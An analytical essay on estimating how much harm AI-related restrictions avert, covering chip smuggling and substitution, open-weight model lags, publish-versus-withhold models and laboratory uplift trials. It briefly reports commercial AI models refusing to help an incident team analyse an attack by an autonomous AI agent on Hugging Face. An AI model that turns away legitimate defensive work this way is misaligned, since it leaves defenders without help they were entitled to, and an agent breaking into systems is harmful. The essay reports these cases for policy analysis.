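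Because l is a share of what the measure blocked, neither percentage equals it. To calculate l, an analyst needs to know how many restricted chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. If they would have bought 4 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, the 660,000 smuggled ones make l about 0.17, and Epoch AI's interval gives a range of 0.07 to 0.40. If they would have bought only 2 million, l is 0.33, with a range of 0.15 to 0.80. Uncertainty about demand matters as much as uncertainty about smuggling, but researchers have put far more work into estimating smuggling.

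The number of chips smuggled is also a poor measure of harm. Grunewald and Fist say that the controls are meant to target military and intelligence projects, and that the agency enforcing the controls would struggle to find out whether smuggled chips reach those projects. If the projects get smuggled chips ahead of other buyers, leakage weighted by harm is higher than leakage measured by number of chips. It is lower if they buy mostly Chinese chips because they fear using American hardware.

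Leakage also depends on which substitutes are available. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the export rules, and Chinese companies bought it in large numbers. In April 2025 the American government restricted the H20 too. According to Epoch AI, the Financial Times found that smugglers then brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July. When the government lifted the restriction in July, grey-market demand seemed to fall. So closing off a legal substitute probably pushed some buyers towards smugglers, which raised l as it lowered u. An estimate that takes l from one year and u from another could easily miss this connection.

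### Chips made in China

The main domestic supplier is Huawei, whose AI chips are called Ascend. In a separate study, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports a SemiAnalysis projection of 805,000 for 2025. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis figures for memory production in its forecasts.

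An Ascend chip is weaker than the chips it replaces. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites researchers at DeepSeek who found that the Ascend 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100. Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million Ascend chips of 2026 to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. At the extremes of Epoch's intervals, the share is still only 6 per cent.

The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI based its forecast on how many chips each source of memory could support.

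| Huawei chips in 2026 | Source of the memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | slower memory, which Chinese factories can make |
| 430,000 | foreign memory, stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | high-bandwidth memory made in China |
| 80,000 | smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Some of Huawei's chips are therefore substitutes made with smuggled memory. If the measure is the ban on finished chips, all 1.5 million count as substitution. If it is the whole package of controls, which also covers memory, the chips with smuggled memory count as leakage. An analyst who takes the leakage total from a smuggling study and the substitution total from a production study may count the same computing power twice.

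Chinese companies bought their stockpile of high-bandwidth memory before the memory controls took effect in December 2024, so it counts as neither leakage nor substitution. It delayed the effect of the controls. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, after which Huawei would depend on Chinese factories and smugglers for memory. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

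The chips Huawei would have sold without the controls are part of the baseline, so only the extra ones count towards u. That number could grow over time. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which Chinese developers pushed onto Ascend chips expose faults in Huawei's software, Huawei fixes them, and more developers find the chips usable. So far the loop has barely started. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei's engineers could not get a training run to finish, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

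In the definition of u, "the same end" means the capability developers get from chips, not the chips themselves. DeepSeek drew attention in early 2025 with models that performed well despite the controls, which many commentators took as proof that the controls had failed. Grunewald and Fist reply that DeepSeek trained those models on chips it bought legally before October 2023, which were only 10 to 30 per cent less powerful than the ones on sale elsewhere. That is a fair answer about DeepSeek, but if developers learn to get the same capability from fewer chips, any count of Huawei's output will understate substitution.

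### Substitution as a waiting time

So far u has been a single number, but its value depends on the period the estimate covers, because most substitutes arrive eventually. Epoch AI puts Huawei three to four years behind Nvidia in performance per chip. The wait is shorter for AI models, because some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models.

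Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works this out for a company that has built a powerful model and must decide whether to publish it. While the company withholds the model, each actor waits a random time for an adequate substitute. The waiting time has an exponential distribution with rate λ, which means that the chance of finding a substitute in the next month, for someone who doesn't yet have one, is always the same. The share of actors still without a substitute after t years is

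exp(−λt)

and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, is λ = 0.95 a year, or an average wait of 1.05 years. This is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement.

At that rate, 39 per cent of these actors have no substitute after one year, and 6 per cent after three. The chain needs the average over the whole period, because the measure does most of its good early on. Over T years the average is

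(1 − exp(−λT)) ÷ (λT)

which for three years comes to 33 per cent, so u is 0.67. The voice-cloning example had u at 0.6. The next table shows what happens if fraudsters find substitutes at Commey's rate from the day the rule takes effect, with everything else unchanged.

| Period of the estimate | Average share without a substitute | Averted harm per year, $ million | Averted harm in total, $ million |
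|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 65% | 145 | 145 |
| 3 years | 33% | 74 | 222 |
| 10 years | 11% | 24 | 236 |

A supporter of the rule can quote $145 million a year and an opponent $24 million, both with correct arithmetic. The total is harder to misuse because it hardly changes after the third year.

If an actor has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. Suppose the rate is 0.2 for stealing the weights, 0.25 for buying access through a middleman and 0.5 for waiting until a foreign developer releases something similar. The total is 0.95. This is another form of the first section's formula for alternative routes, because multiplying the chances of failure means adding the exponents. Closing off theft would raise the three-year average from 33 to 40 per cent, while preventing the foreign release instead would raise it to 55 per cent.

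In this example theft and middlemen are leakage, because the actor ends up with the restricted model itself. Commey puts all the routes into one rate, λ, which covers both l and u. An analyst who uses the 33 per cent for 1 − u and then multiplies by a separate 1 − l subtracts the thefts twice. Splitting the rate and multiplying the averages still gives a slightly wrong answer, because the three-year average is 55 per cent for the two leakage routes alone and 52 per cent for the foreign release alone, which multiply to 28 per cent instead of 33. Both shares are high at the start and low at the end, so the analyst has to multiply them at each moment and then take the average.

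Commey's assumptions exclude some things that plainly happen. Commey assumes that each actor's wait is independent of everyone else's, which rules out a single release that supplies everybody on the same day. Commey also assumes that access is all or nothing, which rules out partial substitutes.

### The lag of open models

A fixed lag is the opposite extreme, in which nobody has a substitute until a certain date and then everybody does. If an open model matches the restricted one after four months and the estimate covers three years, the measure works for 4 of the 36 months and keeps about 11 per cent of its effect.

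The gap between 33 and 11 per cent comes almost entirely from the length of the wait. An exponential wait that averages four months also leaves 11 per cent of the effect over three years, and a fixed wait of 1.05 years leaves 35 per cent. Whether the wait is fixed or exponential matters more over short periods. In the first year, a fixed wait of 1.05 years leaves the whole effect intact, while an exponential wait with the same average leaves 65 per cent.

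In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published an estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Commey reports that the institute found the leading open-weight models perform about as well in cyber security tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's internal tests between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Over a three-year period, a lag of four to seven months leaves between 11 and 19 per cent of the effect.

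The Institute measured the time between the release dates of models with similar test results, not the time a criminal needs to obtain a substitute and put it to work. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model eleven days after announcing it in July 2026, but recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, which few fraudsters own. The tests covered hacking, so the lag may differ for other harms. The evidence on longer attacks comes from a handful of simulated networks, and the Institute considers it weaker than the evidence from its set of 70 narrow tasks. The Institute estimated that a long simulated attack would cost about $85 with a leading closed model and $1.19 with one of the open models. Those figures are based on advertised prices for using the models and exclude the attacker's labour and the work of getting into a real target.

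The effect of a four-month lag also depends on whether a restriction covers one model or every new model. If a company withholds one model, the restriction is useless once an open model catches up. If all leading companies restrict each new model in turn, open models stay four months behind, and the harm in any month is what it would otherwise have been four months earlier. The share of harm this averts depends on how fast harm would otherwise grow. If it would double every year, a permanent four-month delay averts 21 per cent of it. If it would grow by half every year, the delay averts 13 per cent, and if it would not grow, the delay averts nothing after the first four months.

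### Adversaries and defenders

The chain for averted harm covers only people who want to do harm. A restriction can also keep a model from people who would use it for protection, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software. Commey compares how long these defenders and the adversaries each wait for a substitute.

In his baseline, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 0.70 a year, an average wait of 1.43 years. One year after the company decides to withhold the model, 61 per cent of sophisticated adversaries have an equivalent, compared with 50 per cent of defenders. Whenever adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders, restriction leaves adversaries with the capability for longer than defenders, even after discounting later years. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it would add more to what defenders can do than to what adversaries can do.

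Publication can easily help adversaries more than defenders. With substitution rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries' expected capability after one year as to defenders'. If the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, publication can help adversaries more even if they substitute four times as fast as defenders.

Commey also derives a threshold, the rate of substitution above which it is better to publish. Control keeps the model from sophisticated adversaries for some of the time, and publication has other effects, good and bad. Suppose those other effects (help for defenders and businesses, minus misuse by amateurs and the cost of never being able to recall the weights) are together worth 40 per cent of the yearly harm that sophisticated adversaries would do with the model. Then control is better only if it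 keeps the model from them for more than 40 per cent of the time. In Commey's linear version of the model, the discounted share of time for which they have a substitute anyway is λ ÷ (λ + ρ), where ρ is the discount rate, 0.35 a year in his baseline. That share reaches 60 per cent when

λ = 0.35 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 0.525

which is an average wait of 1.9 years. If adversaries find substitutes faster than that, publication is better. There may be no threshold at all. If misuse by amateurs outweighs the benefits of publication, control is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes.

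To test how much the conclusion depends on his assumptions, Commey ran a fuller version of the model on 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs, spread evenly over their plausible ranges. For each combination, he recorded which of four policies did best.

| Policy | Share of points where it does best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safeguards that users can remove | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders early access, then publish | 31.3% |
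| Keep the model under the company's control | 18.3% |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

The speed of adversaries' substitution made less difference than one would expect from the debate over it. Control did best at 25.3 per cent of points in the slowest quarter of the range for substitution and at 12.9 per cent in the fastest. Across the range for misuse by amateurs, the share of points where control did best was 2.5 per cent in the lowest quarter and 38.2 per cent in the highest.

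The results depended heavily on the ranges. When Commey narrowed all of them, control was the best policy at 7.7 per cent of the points. When he widened them, it was best at 32.3 per cent, almost as often as publication with safeguards, at 33.4 per cent. The wide ranges include more cases with slow adversaries and severe misuse, which favour control. Commey warns that none of these percentages is a probability. They mostly reflect how wide he set the ranges, so they do not give the chance that control is the right policy.

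### Marginal risk and what rivals do

In the debate over open models, the marginal risk of a model is the risk it adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. (Murray and colleagues' risk models instead use the term for the risk compared with using no AI.) A restriction can avert at most the marginal risk of the thing it restricts. Commey takes up an argument by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues that the risk of an open model should always be measured against its substitutes.

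Discounting for substitution is right for a single decision, but it can mislead when several companies do it at once. Suppose five companies are each about to publish a model, and any one of the models is enough to enable the same $100 million of fraud a year. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing, because the other four will be available. But a rule that stops all five from publishing would prevent the fraud. So u, the share of the harm that would happen anyway, is 1 for one company acting alone and 0 for the rule. A value of u measured for one company's safeguard is therefore a poor guide to the effect of an industry-wide law, which may avert far more harm than the sum of the companies' separate estimates.

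Some developers have written this reasoning into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

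In an estimate, such a clause makes adoption depend on substitution. Suppose a rival releases an unrestricted voice-cloning model, which raises u from 0.6 to 0.8 and halves the averted harm from $90 million to $45 million. If the services that had been complying respond by dropping their checks, adoption and the averted harm both fall to zero. To meet the condition about overall risk, the services would then have to argue that the remaining $45 million isn't meaningful. An analyst who treats a and u as independent and gives each its own range would miss the possibility that one release raises u and lowers a.

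### When a measure raises harm

The chain assumes that people who switch to a substitute do as much harm as before, so its estimate of the harm averted can't fall below zero. If they do more harm with the substitute, the measure can raise total harm.

Suppose that hosted voice-cloning services limit the number of calls per customer, and a model on the fraudster's own computer doesn't. Let m be the extra harm done by those who switch, as a share of what they did before. The estimate becomes

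averted harm = B × a × d × (1 − l) × [(1 − u) × r − u × m]

In the example, $269 million of fraud moves to other software. If that fraud grows by 10 per cent there, the averted harm falls from $90 million to $63 million. If it grows by a third, the rule averts nothing, and if it grows by half, the rule adds about $45 million of fraud a year.

Displacement, the harm that reappears elsewhere as a share of the harm blocked, puts this in one number. The rule blocks $560 million. With m at zero, $470 million of that happens anyway, by one route or another, and displacement is 84 per cent. With m at 0.5 it is 108 per cent. (Carbon markets have the same problem when protecting one forest sends the loggers to another, although there the word for it is leakage.)

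A company can keep logs for the police while fraudsters use its hosted service, but not after it blocks them and they switch to software on a private computer. A rule that requires blocking can therefore increase harm even if the substitute is no better for fraud than the original, because fewer fraudsters get caught.

Restrictions can also hinder people who are trying to limit the damage. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Commey, its response team tried to analyse the attack with leading models from commercial providers, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself. Nobody knows how much time the team lost to the refusals, and one case can't show how often this happens. But an estimate of the harm a safeguard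 averts should subtract any harm caused by such refusals, which the safeguard's detection rate doesn't measure.

The risk is highest when the main adversary already has a substitute. Commey considers a state that has built or stolen an equivalent model. Withholding the original then doesn't hinder that state, but may deprive its targets of a defensive tool. Control can then be justified only by the other misuse it prevents.

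### Is restriction futile?

Critics often argue that restrictions are futile because chips get smuggled, weights leak, and open models arrive within months. On this view, restrictions inconvenience honest users and barely delay anyone else. The figures above partly support this argument. If everyone who wants to do harm switches as soon as an open model catches up, a safeguard on one model loses about 80 to 90 per cent of its effect over three years.

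The usual reply is that most people who misuse AI are not state agencies. Opportunists use whatever model is easiest to reach and often give up when it refuses. Commey treats such people separately, and notes that if their rate of substitution is close to zero, publishing a model gives them almost its full capability. For the same reason, safeguards on an open model can be worth having even though an expert can remove them.

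Each side can be right about a different group of people. Suppose that half of the harm remaining at the substitution step comes from professionals, who wait four months on average, and half from opportunists, who wait five years. Over three years, the measure keeps 11 per cent of its effect on the professionals and 75 per cent of its effect on the opportunists, which is 43 per cent overall. If professionals cause nine tenths of that harm, the measure keeps 18 per cent overall.

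With such a mixture, extrapolating from rapid early substitution also tends to make a measure look less effective than it is. In the half-and-half case, 43 per cent of the harm is without a substitute after one year. A single exponential curve through that point predicts 8 per cent after three years, but the true figure is 27 per cent, because almost everyone who has not switched by then is an opportunist.

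However, opportunists may not stay slow. If someone turns an open model into a phone app, they won't need to learn how to run the model themselves, and thousands of them could get a substitute in the same week. Commey's model excludes shared events like this, and such an event would weaken the case for restriction more than a gradual rise in λ would.

The futility argument is strongest for harms that need skilled and patient people, such as espionage by states, and weakest for harms that anyone might attempt on impulse. Voice fraud is probably in between. Commey notes that nobody has measured how many attackers depend on easy public access. For fraud, police could get part of the answer by checking how many of the people a service turned away appear in later cases, what software they used by then, and how long they took to switch.

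## How much harm falls when misuse becomes harder

The last share, the harm response r, applies to the $179 million of voice fraud that remains after leakage and substitution. Without a cloned voice, some of the fraudsters give up, while others phone in their own voice and either fail or get the money anyway.

Losing the tool can change how many people try, how often they succeed, and how much they take when they do. With each of these written as a fraction of its value with the tool,

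r = 1 − attempts × success rate × harm per success

Suppose a fifth of the fraudsters give up, and the rest succeed five eighths as often as before but take as much each time. Then r is 1 − 0.8 × 0.625 × 1 = 0.5, the value in the example.

Researchers can measure the change in the success rate by giving the same task to people with and without AI. They can't easily measure how many people would give up, because they pay participants to turn up and keep trying. In this example, an experiment would show success falling to five eighths of its original rate and suggest an r of 0.375, which lowers the estimate of averted harm from $90 million to $67 million.

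### The shape of the response

An experiment also rarely covers a whole crime. It might test whether people can write a convincing script or complete one stage of a longer project. To estimate averted harm from an experiment's result, an analyst has to assume how harm depends on the capability it measured.

If harm is proportional to capability, halving the capability halves the harm. If the response is diminishing, each gain in capability adds less harm than the one before, so an actor who loses half his capability can still do more than half the harm. With a threshold, harm stays the same until capability falls below the minimum the crime requires, then stops. The table applies each relationship to the $179 million, using a square root for the diminishing response and 40 per cent of the original capability for the threshold.

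| Capability lost | Averted harm, proportional | Averted harm, diminishing | Averted harm, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $36 million | $19 million | nothing |
| 50% | $90 million | $52 million | nothing |
| 80% | $143 million | $99 million | $179 million |

A proportional response is plausible for a fraudster who makes a fixed number of calls a day and now succeeds on half as many. The response is diminishing if he compensates by calling more people or by calling the most gullible first. A threshold response suits projects that need a minimum of competence, such as building a weapon that either works or doesn't.

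With a diminishing response, the first half of the lost capability averts $52 million and the second half averts the other $127 million. A weak measure can therefore look like a poor investment even when a stronger version would be a good one.

A population's total response can be proportional to the help available even if each person's response is all or nothing. This happens when people's thresholds are spread evenly, from those who need almost no help to those who need all of it.

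Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, give a reason to doubt that biological harm rises and falls in proportion to access to information. Getting information is an early stage of a biological attack, and an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Someone who lacks those will fail with or without AI, so taking the AI away averts no harm. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study testing how access to information through AI affects the later stages.

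However, AI might help at several stages, and the effects of losing that help compound. If losing it cuts the chance of success by 20 per cent at each of three stages, the chance of completing all three falls by 49 per cent. An experiment on only one stage would measure less than half of that effect.

### A trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet without AI (76 people) or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks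 that model the making of a virus.

This comparison fits the definition of r well, because the internet group had neither the restricted thing nor a substitute. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial leaves out some of the barriers Peppin and colleagues describe.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

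Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. They calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore fitted a statistical model that pools the results of all five tasks in the trial. The model estimates that the success rate for a typical task is 1.42 times as high with AI, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that the ratio is above 1. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Both estimates deserve less weight than those from a planned analysis, because the researchers chose the method after the trial.

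Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. But participants who used AI more did no better on the only task with enough successes to test this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

### Help on paper and help in the laboratory

Studies of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found AI makes non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus.

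Researchers call all of these effects "uplift", meaning the improvement in people's performance from access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends against "uplift study" as a main term, partly because the term doesn't specify what the study measured. An analyst who needs the effect on laboratory work but uses the fourfold figure for written answers could get an estimate of r that is several times too high.

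According to Transformer, the Institute has also found in internal studies that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Their success alone doesn't show how much the AI helped, since five people in Hong and colleagues' trial completed the core tasks with only the internet.

### What forecasters expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the trial. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many participants would complete the core tasks. The table shows their median forecasts, and its last column divides the AI figure by the internet figure.

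| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters estimated both success rates most accurately, and the virologists least accurately. Parry and colleagues suggest that skill at forecasting may matter more here than knowledge of the field, though they caution against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result. But r depends on the ratio between the two rates, which the virologists estimated best. They greatly overestimated what novices can do, both with and without AI, and those errors partly cancel in the ratio. There were only 17 virologists, so their accuracy on the ratio may be luck.

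The forecasters also estimated the chance that, in 2028, people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 per cent. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The revision was small, given that they had expected the AI group to succeed five times as often as it did. They may think that novices' laboratory skills have little to do with the risk, or that a trial of 2025 models is weak evidence about 2028.

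### From a fivefold uplift to a doubled risk

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what they would believe if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models and got a different result. By their summary, the forecasters would double their estimated chance of an outbreak if the new trial found a fivefold uplift. This is a rare attempt to quantify the link between a measured capability and harm.

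Suppose harm is proportional to capability raised to some power b. If five times the capability gives twice the harm, then 5 to the power b equals 2, so

b = ln 2 ÷ ln 5 = 0.43

Taking away a k-fold uplift divides capability by k, and so

r = 1 − k^(−0.43)

Removing a fivefold uplift therefore cuts the harm by half, and removing the 1.42-fold uplift for a typical task cuts it by about 14 per cent. The forecasters were asked about completing all the core tasks, so the 1.32-fold uplift is the better match, and removing it cuts the harm by 11 per cent.

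"Doubled" is a rounded figure. The median forecasts were 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of the AI group succeeded, 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent did, and 1.3 per cent if half did. Going from 0.3 to 0.7 is a 2.3-fold increase, which makes the exponent 0.53 and raises the 14 per cent figure to 17 per cent.

The third forecast fits the curve poorly. With an exponent of 0.43, a tenfold uplift should give a risk of 0.8 per cent, but the forecasters gave 1.3 per cent. A straight line fits better. If the risk is 0.2 per cent plus 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of success in the AI group, the three values are 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2 per cent. On this reading, 0.2 per cent is the baseline risk from states, skilled individuals and laboratory accidents, and the rest is proportional to what novices can do.

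The next table gives r for each shape. The uplifts of 0.74, 1.42 and 2.62 are the lower end, estimate and upper end of the range for a typical task in the trial. The straight line assumes that 5 per cent succeed without AI.

| Uplift removed | r, proportional | r, exponent of 0.43 | r, straight line with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | −35% | −14% | −9% |
| 1.42 | 30% | 14% | 12% |
| 2.62 | 62% | 34% | 35% |
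| 5 | 80% | 50% | 57% |

The last two columns are close because both come from the same forecasts. The choice between them and the proportional column depends on which outbreaks the chain still includes at this step. If B covers all outbreaks that people cause, and no earlier step has removed those that don't involve novices, the floor belongs in the calculation and a fivefold uplift gives an r of 0.57. If an earlier step has already removed outbreaks caused by states or accidents, only the novices' part remains, and the same uplift gives an r of 0.8.

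### Why the relation may not carry over

The forecasters estimated that the risk would double if a trial in 2026 found a fivefold uplift. From that result, they would learn that AI had become much better at biology, and they would probably expect it to help trained scientists and organised groups more too. Their estimate includes the risk from that extra help. A measure that keeps AI away from some novices leaves this risk in place, so it could avert a smaller part of the total risk than the formula suggests.

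Applying the formula to a 1.42-fold uplift is a further assumption, because nobody asked the forecasters about uplifts between one and five. If there is a threshold at threefold, say, removing a 1.42-fold uplift averts nothing. The relation also compares the medians of 77 people who disagreed enormously about the level of risk, and it concerns one kind of catastrophe in one year. Nothing in the survey supports using 0.43 for voice fraud or hacking. (In a separate study, experts estimated the effect of safeguards on biological risk directly.)

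### When the sign is uncertain

The lower end of the trial's interval, 0.74, would mean that people did worse with AI. Taking it away would then make them more capable, and r would be negative. For the core tasks, the planned comparison's interval extends even lower, from 0.24 to 2.62. With an exponent of 0.43, that range corresponds to anything from an 85 per cent increase in harm to a 34 per cent reduction.

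A negative effect is possible because bad advice wastes time. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the AI group's transcripts and notebooks with a colleague and found that the models often gave wrong advice. In one task, 60 people got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. The review found that only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 succeeded.

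Still, a large negative effect seems unlikely. Everyone in the AI group could also use the internet, and could ignore the AI if it kept getting things wrong. Their belief that it was helping them fell between the second week and the eighth, so some seem to have noticed its mistakes. An attacker with a free choice of tools would probably notice them too, and ignore the AI.

Replacing the negative values with zero biases the average upwards, even if a safeguard can't help an attacker. Part of the interval lies below 1 because the trial was small, and chance errors also stretch it upwards, but the replacement cuts off only the low side. An analyst with good reason to rule out negative effects should build that assumption into the statistical model from the start, which changes the whole distribution.

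### What newer models would change

The trial's models are now more than a year old. In a post published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's co-authors notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He proposes repeating such trials about every six months (METR, 2026).

The reanalysis gives some reason to expect a different result. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. In that one task, 41 per cent of the 29 people who used a workable approach succeeded, so practical skill was less of an obstacle than it had seemed. If all 60 had received correct advice and succeeded at the same rate in the practical work, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who found a workable approach may also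 have been more capable.

The forecasters were more cautious. After seeing the 2025 results, they expected 7 per cent of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030.

Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues discuss such trials as future work, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on the 2025 trial for the effect on laboratory work. Even so, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, as MCNAIR notes in a review of the company's risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a reason to take a higher r seriously, but it doesn't provide a value for r.

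The 2025 trial had 153 participants and cost $1.9 million. A repeat of the same size would almost certainly detect a fivefold uplift, which would raise the success rate from 6.6 to 33 per cent. But an 80 per cent chance of detecting a statistically significant 1.4-fold uplift in completing the core tasks would require roughly 1,600 people in each group. A trial that large would be expensive, so researchers would do better to compare progress through the intermediate steps, where more people succeed.

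A repeat would also be easier to interpret than the original, because there is now a baseline for what novices can do without AI, which experts used to dispute. It would not show how trained people respond to losing AI. They may gain more from AI than novices do, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Even if a new trial put the uplift at exactly five, r would still be either 0.5, using the forecasters' rounded relation, or 0.8, assuming a proportional response.

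## Safety research and training, where someone else might have done the work

A research grant doesn't block anyone. It pays for something, such as a better filter, that may block people later if it works and companies use it. The chain therefore needs three more shares in front of the old ones:

averted harm = p × w × (1 − q) × the harm the finished result would avert

Here p is the chance that the work succeeds, and w is the chance that developers use a successful result. The last share, q, is replaceability, or how much of the work others would have done anyway in time to matter.

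Suppose a university team wants to build a better impersonation detector that would raise the detection rate at the voice-cloning services from 0.8 to 0.95. With the other shares unchanged, the rule would then avert $106 million a year instead of $90 million, a gain of $17 million when calculated from unrounded figures. If the team has a 30 per cent chance of success and the services have a 50 per cent chance of using the detector, the grant is worth an expected $2.5 million a year, provided nobody else would have built it.

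Like every share in the chain, q is conditional on the steps before it. Suppose the problem is as likely to be easy as hard. The team succeeds 50 per cent of the time if it is easy and 10 per cent if it is hard, or 30 per cent overall. Rival teams would succeed 80 per cent of the time if it is easy and 10 per cent if it is hard, or 45 per cent overall. But five sixths of the team's successes come on easy problems, which its rivals would probably have solved too. So q is 0.68 rather than 0.45, and the grant is worth $0.8 million a year instead of $1.4 million.

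### Replacing a person

The same question comes up when someone chooses a career. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned the job down, another surgeon would probably have performed most of them, in which case she saved far fewer than 100 lives by taking it.

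80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, had promoted this argument in its early days and used the article to apologise for presenting it too simply. Some readers had concluded that taking a job at a good organisation achieves almost nothing because someone else would take it. It gives three reasons to doubt this. An employer may leave a skilled job unfilled if its first choice declines. The first choice may be much better than the runner-up. If the first choice accepts, the runner-up can do something useful elsewhere.

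Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory has an 80 per cent chance of filling a post without its first choice, and that the runner-up would do 70 per cent as much good in it. Then q is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the first choice adds 44 per cent of what she appears to add. If the runner-up, once free, does half as much good elsewhere as she would have done in the post, that adds another 28 per cent, for a total of 72 per cent. The result can be negative if the person who takes the job is worse at it than the one she displaced.

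### A result that arrives early

Most research would eventually be done by someone else. If a grant funds a detector that another team would have built two years later, the grant's benefit is the harm the detector averts in those two years.

Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, describes how the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, accounts for the possibility that someone else would have done the work its health and development grants fund. Staff multiply the benefits per year by the years of benefits and the chance of success, then divide by the cost. If a discovery would have come eventually, they count only the years by which the grant brings it forward. The default is five years, with fewer in busy fields and more in neglected ones.

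If someone else would have built the detector two years later, the grant is worth two years at $2.5 million a year, or $5 million. If nobody else would have built it within ten years, the grant is worth $25 million over that period. An analyst who is unsure which is true can weight the two cases by their probabilities. With a 70 per cent chance of the first and a 30 per cent chance of the second, the average is 4.4 years, or $11 million. This average already accounts for rivals who might have built the detector, so multiplying it by 1 − q would discount for them twice.

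Counting two years of benefit is right for fraud, which happens every year, but not for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Suppose a safety technique will be ready in three years with a grant and in five without it, and some developer will eventually deploy a system that is disastrous without the technique. The grant helps only if that system arrives in the fourth or fifth year. If the system is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years, the chance of that is 0.2, so 1 − q is 0.2. If it is certain to arrive within three years, the grant achieves nothing.

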